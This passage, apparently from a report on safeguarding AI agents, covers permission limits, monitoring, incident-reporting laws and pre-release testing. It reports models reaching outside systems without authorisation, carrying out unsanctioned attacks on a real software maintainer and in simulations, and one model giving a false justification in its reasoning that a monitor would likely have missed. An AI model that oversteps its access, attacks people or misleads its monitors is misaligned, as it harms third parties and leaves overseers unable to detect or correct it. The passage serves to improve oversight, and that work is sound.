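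Limits on permissions work even when the developer has misjudged the agent. An agent with no internet access can't attack a real maintainer, regardless of its reasoning about the maintainer. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. Limits also make an agent less useful, and they can fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

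Monitoring can stop an agent only if it detects the problem in time. AISI discovered the July incident when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network, and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed one of its four incidents. The company didn't find that incident, which dated from January 2026, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

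A monitor that relies on an agent's stated reasoning can miss a violation if that reasoning falsely justifies it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor probably wouldn't have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning gave an invalid justification for its actions. Comparing the agent's actions with a list of what it may access avoids this problem. The developer should also decide before launch what will stop the release, such as one unauthorized payment, because it will be tempting to explain the payment away afterwards.

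Incident reports can warn other developers and governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident.

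These duties cover only a narrow range of failures. California's definition includes deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A deleted company database or an unwanted purchase wouldn't qualify. A failed attack on a software maintainer probably wouldn't either, so regulators could miss a useful warning.

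### The case for relying on tests

The 3/n bound limits what a developer can conclude from clean results, but an observed failure is informative even in a small test. AISI tested Astra before its public release and reported more unsanctioned attacks than with earlier OpenAI models (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). That was enough to show a problem worth guarding against, even though the rate in real use remained unknown. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such behavior seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same while attacking a real person.

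There is also some evidence that simulated tests reflect real conduct. Mythos 5 took far more unsanctioned actions than Sol on the live internet, and it also attacked far more often in the simulations (60% against 7%), a difference too large to be due to chance. This is only one comparison, and the researchers designed the simulations after the incident, but a useful test should produce this kind of agreement.

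The other protections also depend partly on tests. In the staged release, the 300 clean runs were the only basis for starting with 1,000 tasks a day. A developer who skipped those runs would learn from users about common failures that an inexpensive test could have found first. Tests also show which permissions to withhold and what a monitor should look for.

Testing matters most when a release is hard to reverse. A company can withdraw an agent that runs on its own servers. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot recall the copies.
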